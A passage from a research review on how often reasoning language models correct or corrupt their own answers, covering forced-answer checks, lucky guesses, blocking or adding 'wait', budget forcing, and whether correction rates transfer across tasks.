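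They also sorted the changes into gains, losses and moves between wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers over two rounds, with more losses than gains. Its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so comparing accuracy before and after would have missed most of the changes.

Some studies report only totals. In Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on GSM8K, the number of right answers fell from 191 out of 200 to 183 after one round. Reitich calculates the range of gains and losses consistent with these totals. There must have been eight more losses than gains, and only nine answers were wrong initially, so there were between 0 and 9 gains and between 8 and 17 losses. The corruption rate was between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

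*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found no earlier work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually suited to it. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples) both helped. According to *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning on examples usually fails to teach valid self-correction, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, can improve it.

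Ma and colleagues measured changes of answer within a single response. They built training examples from several of a model's own wrong solutions followed by a right one. After each wrong solution they added "Wait, let me recheck my solution" and a check that found the answer incorrect. They trained the model on the checks and the last solution but not on the wrong ones, and then applied reinforcement learning. They compared the first answer in each response with the last. For a model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning raised the "incorrect to correct" rate and lowered the "correct to incorrect" rate.

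Their data also show how both rates depend on two steps. The model corrects an answer if it rejects a wrong one and then finds the right one, and corrupts an answer if it rejects a right one and replaces it with a wrong one. With the same base model, a check that solved the problem again accepted 91% of right first answers and caught 57% of wrong ones. A check from a different angle accepted 83% and caught 68%. On 1,000 questions with 800 right at first, the different-angle check would catch about 23 more wrong answers but reject about 67 more right ones. Rejecting a right answer does no harm if the model then solves the problem again and gets the same answer. Ma and colleagues preferred the different-angle check because its verdicts were less biased towards "correct".

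Even this set-up differs from an ordinary reasoning trace, because the training makes the model check every solution and try again whenever a check fails. In an ordinary trace, the model decides whether to look again. It may do so mainly when something already seems wrong, which would make its changes better than those that follow a routine request for a review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request itself may bias a model towards choosing another option, and Yang and colleagues blame prompts such as "Are you sure?" for making models abandon right answers.

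A finished answer is what the user would have received without the review, so the net gain measures what the review added. A candidate answer halfway through a trace may be a guess that the model would never have submitted. Correcting such a guess still counts as a gain, even though the user would never have seen the mistake.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a finding by Tsui (2025) that language models can fix an error when it appears to be someone else's, but systematically fail to fix the same error in their own output. A correction rate from a test that presents the earlier answer as a user's could therefore be higher than the rate at which a model corrects its own errors within a trace.

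## How often does a model reach the right answer and then lose it?

Estimates range from about 2% to 33% of questions. They vary partly because the models and the difficulty of the questions differ, and partly because some researchers check the answer more often during the trace. Checking more often finds more losses, but it also picks up more lucky guesses, which count as losses if the model later drops them.

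Researchers came across these losses while looking for ways to save tokens. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that a model answered a few questions correctly only when its reasoning was cut short, and concluded that stopping at the right time could raise accuracy as well as reduce token use.

### Checking after every line

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) counted how often models reach the right answer and then lose it. They gave six sets of questions to five models that reason about images as well as text. They forced an answer before any working and again after every line of the trace by adding "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box.

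They call everything after the first correct forced answer overthinking. It is "verbose" if the final answer is also right, because the extra working only wastes tokens, and "harmful" if the final answer is wrong. On the counting problem, where the correct answer is 24, the sequence 28, 24, 24 is verbose and 24, 24, 28 is harmful. The sequence 24, 28, 24 is also verbose, because the final answer is right. The loss rate is the share of all questions on which the overthinking is harmful.

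On VMCBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the five models lost the right answer on 4–10% of questions. On MathVista, which includes more maths, they lost it on 7–14%. The highest figure in the text is 23.3%, for the model R1-VL on the harder MathVision.

Caldarella and colleagues also ran two language models on questions without images, taken from GPQA and AIME 2025. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME is a school maths competition.

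| Model and questions | Right with no working | Right after the full trace | Right at some point | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Qwen3 ended with a wrong answer on about 42% of the AIME problems, and on four fifths of those it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these figures are rough.

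The "right at some point" column is also the accuracy of a rule that Caldarella and colleagues call "optimal length", which stops the model at its first right answer. The rule succeeds on every question where any forced answer was right, so its improvement over the full trace, up to 33 points here, always equals the loss rate. Caldarella and colleagues describe this improvement as a sign that models don't know when to stop, but it adds no evidence beyond the loss rate. As they acknowledge, nobody could use the rule in practice, because it needs the answer key to recognise a right answer.

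To find out what goes wrong, they examined 4,842 losing traces from the image questions. Another model compared the last point at which the forced answer was right with the full trace, and labeled the main error in between. Most losses came from misreading the image or from faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any set of questions. In one trace, the model correctly counted 6 bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to 5. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although it had explained that herring would increase.

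The "logical" label covers changes of answer made without new evidence, much like a drift from one project to another in a preference task. However, the labelling model had to choose one of three error types even in doubtful cases, and none of them was "the right answer had been a guess". It therefore probably labelled correct guesses that were later abandoned as "logical".

### Checking ten times, or only at the start

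*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, studies Gemma 4-12b-it, an open model from Google. Its author was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on a programming benchmark at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below. That result compares separate runs, so the author looked for correct answers lost within a single trace by making Gemma answer after each tenth of the trace.

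Gemma gave the right answer and then lost it on 12.2% of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The rate was 28.8% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a high-quality subset of GPQA. By the post's stricter measure, "normalised loss", the rates were 3.7% and 7.6%.

Ballon and colleagues found lower rates on the same two sets. The five models they tested lost the right answer on 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions and 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions. They compared only the forced answers at the start and end of the trace, so they did not count cases where a model started with a wrong answer, found the right one partway through and then lost it. The Gemma figures include those cases. The models also differ, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

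### How lucky guesses turn into losses

Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right, and picks one at random every time a researcher forces an answer. Its final answer is right 25% of the time, however long it reasons. But the more often the researcher checks, the more likely it is that one of the earlier guesses was right:

| Checks before the final answer | Right at least once before the end | Right, then lost | Accuracy if stopped at the first right answer |
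|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 58% | 43% | 68% |
| 9 | 92% | 69% | 94% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 75% | Almost 100% |

With nine checks, a model that knows nothing seems to reach the right answer on 92% of all questions and to lose it on 69%. A researcher who stops the model at its first right answer raises its accuracy to 94%, but only by using the answer key to pick out lucky guesses.

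Real models answer some questions reliably and guess on others. If a model consistently answered 60% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly and guessed like this on the other 40%, it would show a loss on 28% of all questions, about the same as Gemma, without ever abandoning an answer that was more than a guess. Guessing would probably produce somewhat fewer losses in a real trace, because each forced answer follows from nearly the same text as the one before, which makes the guesses less independent.

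Even a single early check counts some lucky guesses as right answers. In the study by Ballon and colleagues, Qwen3-4B got 30.8% of GPQA Diamond right with no working and 54.4% after the full trace. A model would score 30.8% if it could solve about 8% of the questions and guessed the rest, getting about 23% right by luck. To reach 54.4%, it would have to get about half of the guessed questions right by the end of its traces. If it did no better on the questions it had guessed right than on those it had guessed wrong, it would lose about half of its lucky answers, or 11% of all questions. The same calculation for all five models gives loss rates between 7% and 13%, close to the measured 7–11%. Lucky guesses could therefore account for all of the losses on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the calculation gives 2–4% and the measured rate was 4–5%. The extra losses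 may have another cause, or the models may first narrow ten options down to a few and then guess.

The Gemma post acknowledges this problem and describes an attempt to address it by rerunning the questions on which Gemma had lost the right answer. Gemma lost the answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on questions it had got right at the end or had got wrong throughout. So some questions are more prone to these losses than others. But a model that guesses on a question once will probably guess on it again, so the reruns don't show whether Gemma was guessing or really changed its mind.

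The post's data on the model's confidence are somewhat better evidence. In about a quarter of the reruns, Gemma lost an answer it had given a probability above 0.9, which doesn't look like a random pick. However, Ballon and colleagues found that models grow more confident during a trace whether they are right or wrong, and that by the end their confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so an answer given with high confidence could still be a guess.

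### Do free-form questions rule out guessing?

Caldarella and colleagues argue that random guessing doesn't explain the losses they found. Among questions that a model got right at some point, it lost the right answer on 24% of free-form questions, where the model writes its own answer, and 11% of multiple-choice questions. Guessing should produce the opposite pattern, because a random guess is more likely to be right when there are only a few options.

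This is good evidence against blind guessing, and so are the AIME results. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 370 lines. Qwen3 hit the right answer at some point in 80% of the traces that ended wrong. Even picking a new random number after each line would have hit it in only about 31% of them.

But models don't guess blindly on free-form questions, so the format doesn't prevent them from reaching the right answer by chance. A model that can't decide whether the counting problem excludes multiples of 15 is in practice choosing between two options, 24 and 28. If it wavers between them for the whole trace, it will almost certainly give 24 at some point, and it may well finish on 28.

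The comparison also mixes question format with difficulty. The free-form questions come from the maths sets, where the models tend to be less accurate and write longer traces. Longer traces contain more forced answers, and harder questions leave a model undecided more often. Marking errors are also more likely on free-form answers. A fairer test would use the same questions in both formats and check each trace the same number of times.

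Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report results that suggest the opposite in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They tried several lengths of reasoning on each question and used the answer key to pick the shortest one that gave a right answer. For four of their five models, choosing the length this way helped more on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about factual accuracy than on maths and science. One model, R1-Qwen3-8B, scored 49% on the factual questions with no reasoning and 54% with full reasoning, but 73% when the key chose the length. For comparison, someone answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would score 75% if they had two tries at each question and kept the better result. The two groups of questions differ in topic as well as format, so these results don't settle the matter either.

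Using the key to choose also raised scores on programming problems by 3 to 13 points, although a model is very unlikely to write a working program by luck. The model makes one attempt at the program for each length, and using the key means choosing an attempt that passes the tests, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

The same selection makes accuracy appear to fall after the best stopping point. *TRACES* (2026) reports that the share of right answers peaks at the step chosen with the answer key and then drops. That step is by definition the first one with a right answer, so the share can only stay the same or fall afterwards.

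Stopping rules that don't use the answer key do much worse. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps, and average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested two common rules on five models and five sets of questions. Stopping when the model was very confident gave a wrong answer 44% of the time, and stopping after three identical answers in a row gave one 64% of the time. The models would have got some of those questions wrong anyway, so these figures don't measure how much the rules lowered accuracy.

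### Continuing from the right answer

A commenter on the Gemma post pointed out that rerunning a whole question mostly measures how hard the question is. The commenter proposed keeping the trace up to the point where the model had the right answer and having the model continue from there several times. If most continuations ended wrong, the right answer had been fragile. The author liked the idea but replied that most continuations would also end wrong if the model had only guessed the right answer.

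Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, ran an experiment of this kind with a small DeepSeek model on Math500 problems. They made the model give an answer every 512 tokens and took the first point in each trace where the answer was right, if it came within the first 2,048 tokens. This gave 379 points, which they chose without looking at how the traces ended. The model then continued four times from each point.

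The continuations ended with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.2%). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, only 48% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98% at the other points. A rate of 48% is roughly what one would expect if the model were about equally likely to give either of two answers.

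The objection about guessing applies here too. Some of the 379 right answers may have been lucky, in which case 3.6% overestimates how often this model abandons an answer it has worked out. The figure is also low partly because the questions are easier than those in GPQA or AIME. On a harder set of competition problems, where the model's final accuracy was 49%, 3.8% of traces had a right answer early on and a wrong one at the end.

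Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy would improve if the answer key were used to choose the best stopping point in each trace. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points for the small model and 2.5 points for a larger one, which is only two more correct traces in each case. Caldarella and colleagues found much larger gains, of 20 to 33 points, in their language-only results. The difference is probably partly because Zhou and colleagues used easier questions and checked each trace much less often.

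Repeated sampling can separate real losses from lucky guesses more directly. If a model is guessing among four options, its chance of being right is 25% at every point, even though a single forced answer may be right early and wrong later. In a real loss, the chance of being right falls. Nguyen and colleagues stopped traces at random points and drew eight answers at each. They compared the results with the best-fitting pattern in which the chance of a right answer never falls. The drops were larger than random variation around that pattern would produce, so at least some losses are real, although the test doesn't measure what share of the published loss rates they make up.

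*Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) offers another sign that the real losses lower accuracy only slightly. Its experiment stopped a model once a score based on the confidence and correctness of its forced answers passed a threshold. Stopping there removed every right-to-wrong change, which had made up 5.4% of cases, but raised accuracy only from 46.0% to 48.4%.

### Setting losses beside gains

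Net gain depends on both gains and losses, so researchers have to count them in the same way, but the obvious method is misleading.

The model that guesses among four options shows why. With nine checks before the end, it is right at some point and wrong at the end on 69% of questions. It is wrong at some point and right at the end on only 25%, because its final answer is right only that often. Losses seem to outnumber gains by almost three to one, yet the model is no less accurate at the end than at the start. Comparing the same two points on every question, such as the first and last answers, removes the problem. Between those two answers, the model goes from right to wrong on 19% of questions and from wrong to right on another 19%.

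Ballon and colleagues compare two fixed points in this way and find far more gains than losses. On GPQA Diamond, full reasoning raised accuracy by a net 18 to 31 points, with 7–11% of questions going from right to wrong. Each model must therefore have made more than 2.5 gains for every loss. On MMLU-Pro, the ratio was above 4. However, many of these gains only replace a guess the model made before any working.

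In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, Qwen3 lost a right answer at some point on 22% of GPQA questions. Answering with no working would have prevented all of those losses, but the model's accuracy was 19 points lower that way than after the full trace.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the later part of a trace still helps by looking at traces between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When they compared the same traces at neighbouring checkpoints, gains exceeded losses by a total of 8.5 percentage points for the small model and 20 for the larger one. Accuracy among the traces still running fell as the token count rose, but only because easy problems finish early and the remaining traces are increasingly the hard ones.

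A similar effect may explain another result from Caldarella and colleagues, who report that a model's chance of still being right falls to about 20% roughly 100 steps after its first right answer. Their models' traces averaged only about 17 lines, so very few can have run that long, and those few were probably on questions that were unusually hard for the models.

Gains also exceeded losses in Zhou and colleagues' other nine set-ups, which included four more models. The result is least certain for very long traces. When they let the small model write up to 16,384 tokens, the net gain after the first 4,096 was 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the questions were maths problems.

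## What happens when “wait” is added or removed?

Blocking "wait" and similar words makes reasoning traces roughly 10–30% shorter on text questions. It usually has little effect on maths accuracy, though accuracy drops for some models and tasks. Prompting a model to look again has more varied effects. It raised maths accuracy by 8 percentage points for one small model and lowered it by 4 for another.

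### Blocking the words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities before it picks the next token. To block a word without retraining the model, a researcher replaces its logit with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. The probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion. Suppose a model has just written "The answer is 28" and would continue with "Wait" 60% of the time, "So" 30% and "The" 10%. With "Wait" blocked, it continues with "So" 75% of the time and "The" 25%.

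*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method called NoWait. It uses a list of 17 words that often mark a new turn in a trace. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "double-check", but also common words such as "but", "again" and "maybe". For each model, NoWait blocks every token that contains a listed word, apart from accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh".

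They tested three models on AIME and on AMC 2023, an easier school competition:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, NoWait | Average tokens, normal | Average tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
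| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, with an average gain of 1.2 points. Most of these differences are too small to mean much. QwQ-32B's two-point drop on AIME 2024, for example, amounts to three answers out of 150, because each model attempted the 30 problems five times. Token use fell by 13% to 31%, which is a much clearer effect.

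Part of the effect on accuracy may come from more traces finishing within the token limit. Wang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the trace reached 32,768 tokens before the model had finished reasoning. Shorter traces are less likely to reach that limit, so blocking the words could raise accuracy without preventing any changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

NoWait preserves accuracy less well outside these maths tests. On questions about images, accuracy fell for both models on all four sets of questions. Seven of the eight drops were between 0.1 and 4 points, and the largest was 7.3 points, for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on EMMA-mini. Accuracy also fell on hard maths problems for three smaller Qwen3 models trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model's output. These models lost little accuracy on AMC 2023, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024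 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the wording of the traces they learned from and can't check their work properly without it.

Blocking words like "wait" doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example, while solving an AMC problem under NoWait, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations. The normal trace for the same problem repeated essentially the same algebra five times. So NoWait seems to remove many repeated checks while leaving some useful ones in place.

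### Penalties and selective blocking

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, ran a similar test on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Penalising eight words and phrases, including "wait", "hold on" and "however", shortened its responses on Math500 by about 1,000 tokens each and left accuracy about the same at all five levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues found large losses in other distilled models, but those models also coped well on the easier test, and Math500 is fairly easy.

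Under the penalty, the share of errors that Ding and colleagues attribute to excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Accuracy was stable, which suggests that the total number of errors stayed about the same. If so, errors of other kinds more than quadrupled, from 14% of the total to 63%. Some of these are probably problems that the model used to leave unfinished and now answers incorrectly. Others could be mistakes that the model would have caught by checking its work.

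In the same study, wrong responses contained twice as many of these words as right ones. This doesn't show that the words cause mistakes, because harder problems lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers. Wrong responses would therefore contain more of these words even if every "wait" were useful.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the reflections that merely confirm what the model has already written, which they call self-affirmation reflections. To find them, they collected one solution from a small DeepSeek model for each of 500 maths problems, then had a larger model pick out the reflective steps and judge which were self-affirming. This labelling was 80.6% accurate on a set of responses they had labelled by hand.

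The first word of a self-affirming passage tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so the model often could just as well have moved on instead of repeating itself. Liu and colleagues therefore block "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3, for example, would keep a "wait" with a probability of 0.6 and block one with a probability of 0.2. Because the probabilities of the two kinds of reflection overlap, the rule also removes some reflections that aren't self-affirming. Liu and colleagues accept this and argue that the model can still begin a necessary check with another word.

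This rule shortens traces less than NoWait does, as expected, because it blocks fewer words. Traces became 18.7% shorter for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 9.1% shorter for QwQ-32B and 8.4% shorter for Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed nearly the same and sometimes improved.

### Why accuracy may not change

If accuracy stays the same without "wait", the rechecking may rarely have changed an answer. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that, for most models, under 2% of pairs of successive answers went from wrong to right.

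But the second looks could also have changed many answers, with gains and losses cancelling out. Or the model could have made the same corrections without the blocked words, as the AMC example suggests. It could write "The question excludes multiples of 15, so the answer is 24" without using the word "wait".

Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they imply different things about a change of answer. If the first is right, changes are rare. If the second is right, they are common, and each is as likely to hurt as to help. If the third is right, changes may be quite reliable even though the word "wait" is useless.

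### Making a model continue

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, the best-known way of adding "wait". The researcher sets a budget for the number of tokens in the trace. If the model tries to end its reasoning early, the software appends "Wait" and the model continues. Once the trace reaches the budget, the software forces an answer.

Budget forcing therefore does two things, depending on the budget. Suppose a model would naturally write 10,000 tokens on a problem. With a budget of 4,000, the software cuts the trace short and never adds a "wait", so this is ordinary forced answering. The software adds a "wait" only if the budget is above 10,000, so only those budgets test the effect of a second look. If accuracy rises as the budget grows from 500 to 4,000 tokens, that is probably because the model can finish more of its working.

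An added "wait" may also lead to others, and so to more than one extra check. When Ding and colleagues inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, the probability of another over the next 20 positions rose about a hundredfold. The probability may still be small, since a hundredfold increase from 0.01% gives only 1%.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues question the value of longer reasoning and propose parallel thinking, where a model makes several separate attempts at a problem instead of extending a single one.

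### A count of gains and losses that doesn't add up

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to look for the point where further reasoning becomes harmful. (This is a different team from Zhou, Rong and Lin, whose study of continued traces appeared earlier.) They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, using 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

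The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the s1 model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.8%. Both declines are small; the DeepSeek model's 0.9-point drop is about half a problem out of 60.

Zhou and colleagues make a stronger claim based on individual changes of answer. They report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, the DeepSeek model lost right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. According to their definition, the count for each budget includes every change between that budget and 16,000 tokens. Gains minus losses must then equal the change in the number of right answers, which makes the counts easy to check:

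| Starting budget | Gains | Losses | Net change, in problems | Implied change in accuracy | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | +80 | +133 points | +17.1 points |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | +35 | +58 points | +8.4 points |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | −18 | −30 points | +1.1 points |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | −55 | −92 points | −0.9 points |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | −72 | −120 points | 0 |

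The counts can't be right as defined. The number of losses should fall or stay the same as the starting budget rises, because a later start leaves fewer steps to count, but it more than doubles. The last row should contain only zeros, because no budget comes after 16,000. The model had only about 33 right answers at 12,000 tokens, so it couldn't have lost a net 55.

Other readings of the table don't make its counts consistent. The counts can't describe single steps between neighbouring budgets, because 118 gains in one step are impossible with 60 problems. The losses also can't run from the start up to each budget while the gains run from each budget to the end, because the model would then have made 118 gains and 45 losses between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net gain of 73 problems out of 60. Pooling several runs could explain the large totals, but not why losses rise under the stated definition.

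The claim about 7,000 tokens also conflicts with the accuracy figures. Accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, so gains must have outnumbered losses. Zhou and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the ratio of losses to gains is more sensitive than accuracy to unstable answers. But if both measures cover the same problems, accuracy must fall whenever losses outnumber gains.

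Another set of figures looks odd. Zhou and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model without budget forcing on 560 problems, 500 from Math500 and the rest from AIME, and report its accuracy for traces of different lengths. Those figures imply about 309 right answers, which would be only 62% on Math500 even if the model had failed every AIME problem. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report 66% on Math500 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that they limited to 750 tokens per answer.

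Zhou and colleagues argue from this unforced run that the harm isn't a side effect of budget forcing, since longer natural traces were also less accurate. But the longer traces also tended to come from harder problems. The study is weak evidence that added reasoning makes models abandon right answers, and its counts shouldn't be included in any estimate of how often late changes help.

### Asking for a second attempt

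d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report more usable counts. They had a model answer each question, then queried it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They marked both answers and compared them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this gave 320,000 pairs of answers to 500 maths problems, pooled over different stages of training and different levels of randomness in the model's sampling.

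Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. There were 50,574 gains and 23,500 losses, or about two gains for every loss, which sounds like good evidence for second looks. But the model had started with about 216,900 wrong answers and only 103,100 right ones. The two rates are therefore almost the same:

c = 50,574 / 216,900 = 23.3%

g = 23,500 / 103,100 = 22.8%

The second attempt changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it changed wrong answers to right ones. It raised accuracy because the first attempt had produced twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the same rates held for a model whose first accuracy was above about 51%, a second attempt would lower its accuracy. A model that started at 66% would lose about 7 points.

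The rates did not stay the same across models. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested two larger models on maths, and their counts give the following:

| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 37% |

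Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points even though it got more than half of the problems right at first, because it corrected wrong answers at twice the rate that it changed right answers to wrong ones. Llama 3.1-8B started with more wrong answers than right ones and still lost 4 points. The same cue can help one model and harm another of similar size, and initial accuracy alone doesn't predict which effect it will have.

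On cryptic crossword clues, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 5,380 wrong answers to right and 5,004 right answers to wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 9.7% to 10.2%. It corrected 7% of its wrong answers but lost 62% of its right ones, so most of those right answers can't have been very secure.

Some of these changes would probably have happened without any cue, because the model samples its words at random. Like guessing, repetition alone would produce about as many gains as losses on average, so it can't explain the surplus of 27,000 gains on maths. But it raises both the correction rate and the corruption rate, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the 23% in each direction comes from the cue.

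d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest using the cue only when a model is uncertain, and report that it helps more in those cases. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They tried three other wordings of the cue on maths problems with the final version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each wording, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy went with 2.2 to 2.5 times the odds of a right second answer, after adjusting for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. But in a similar analysis over many stages of training, the odds rose by only 2%, which could easily be chance. For Llama 3.1-8B they fell by 7%. So the advantage of using the cue on uncertain answers seems to depend on the model and the stage of training.

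### Extra second looks and the model's own changes

All of these experiments measure the effect of making a model reconsider more or less often, not whether the changes it makes unprompted help. In the study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, adding the cue improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on maths, but its traces with an unprompted change of strategy were less accurate than those without one. The effect of adding a cue is therefore a poor guide to the value of the model's own changes.

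The two could also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and changes its answer unprompted on 40 of them, with 30 gains and 10 losses. A researcher then adds "wait" to the other 960 traces, where the model kept its answer, and gets 15 gains and 45 losses, which lowers accuracy by 3 points. Yet a reader who sees an unprompted change should prefer the later answer, since three out of four of those changes were improvements.

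Now suppose the researcher blocks "wait" instead, and the model makes the same 40 changes in other words. Without those changes it would have had 20 fewer right answers, so they were useful even though blocking the word left accuracy the same.

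## Do the rates carry over between maths, code and other checkable tasks?

The rates mostly don't carry over between different kinds of task. Correction and corruption rates predict results fairly well on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. The predictions get worse when the mix of difficulty changes, and between different kinds of task they can be off by more than 50 percentage points. There is less evidence for code, where results depend heavily on whether the model can run tests. This suggests the rates would be a poor guide to changes of preference, since choosing between a clinic and some wells has less in common with a maths problem than writing a program does.

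### Predicting new problems of the same kind

Reitich tested whether the two rates could predict accuracy on new problems. A program generated three batches of 500 arithmetic problems, with 100 at each of five depths (how far the operations are nested inside one another). As in the earlier results, Llama 3.2 and Mistral each made a second attempt after reading the other's solution. Reitich measured the rates on two batches and combined them with first-answer accuracy on the third to predict second-answer accuracy there. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, the predictions were off by only 0.8 percentage points on average. One pair of rates for all depths predicted accuracy as well as a separate pair for each depth.

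Reitich then repeated the calculation one depth at a time, using the same models, prompts and answers. The average error of the overall rates rose to 7.1 points, and at the worst depth it averaged 14.1. Using separate rates for each depth cut these errors to 3.8 and 9.9 points. The overall rates had looked accurate on the full batch partly because overestimates at some depths cancelled out underestimates at others.

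The experiment in which Qwen 2.5 checked Mistral's second answers also included pairs of linear equations. Rates pooled over all the problems overpredicted final accuracy on the linear equations by 12 points, even though linear equations made up a sixth of the pool. Rates from the linear equations alone predicted it with an error of less than 2 points.

Problems outside artificial tests aren't labelled by depth, so Reitich looked for visible features that could sort the school maths problems in GSM8K. Llama wrote two solutions to each problem and Qwen chose between them, so a "correction" here means that Qwen chose a right second solution over a wrong first one. Of six features, the number of sentences in the problem separated the rates best. Qwen's choices raised accuracy on problems of up to five sentences and lowered it on longer ones, from 53.7% to 51.5%. But judging from the reported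 rates, this drop came from five losses and two gains among 134 problems, which could easily be chance. Reitich also picked this feature after seeing the results for all six, and calls the finding exploratory.

The rates can change even on the same problems. Reitich shuffled the order in which Qwen saw four solutions to each of 200 GSM8K problems. The correction rate rose from 26% to 35% and the corruption rate from 2% to 8%.

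Measured rates are more dependable for predicting whether a second attempt will help or hurt, at least when the effect is large. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, rates from two batches predicted a loss at every depth in the third batch. The second attempt lowered accuracy there by an average of 20 points, so skipping it would have been right.

All these predictions also need *a*, the accuracy of the first answers on the new problems. Reitich could calculate it because those problems had an answer key.

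### When the type of task changes

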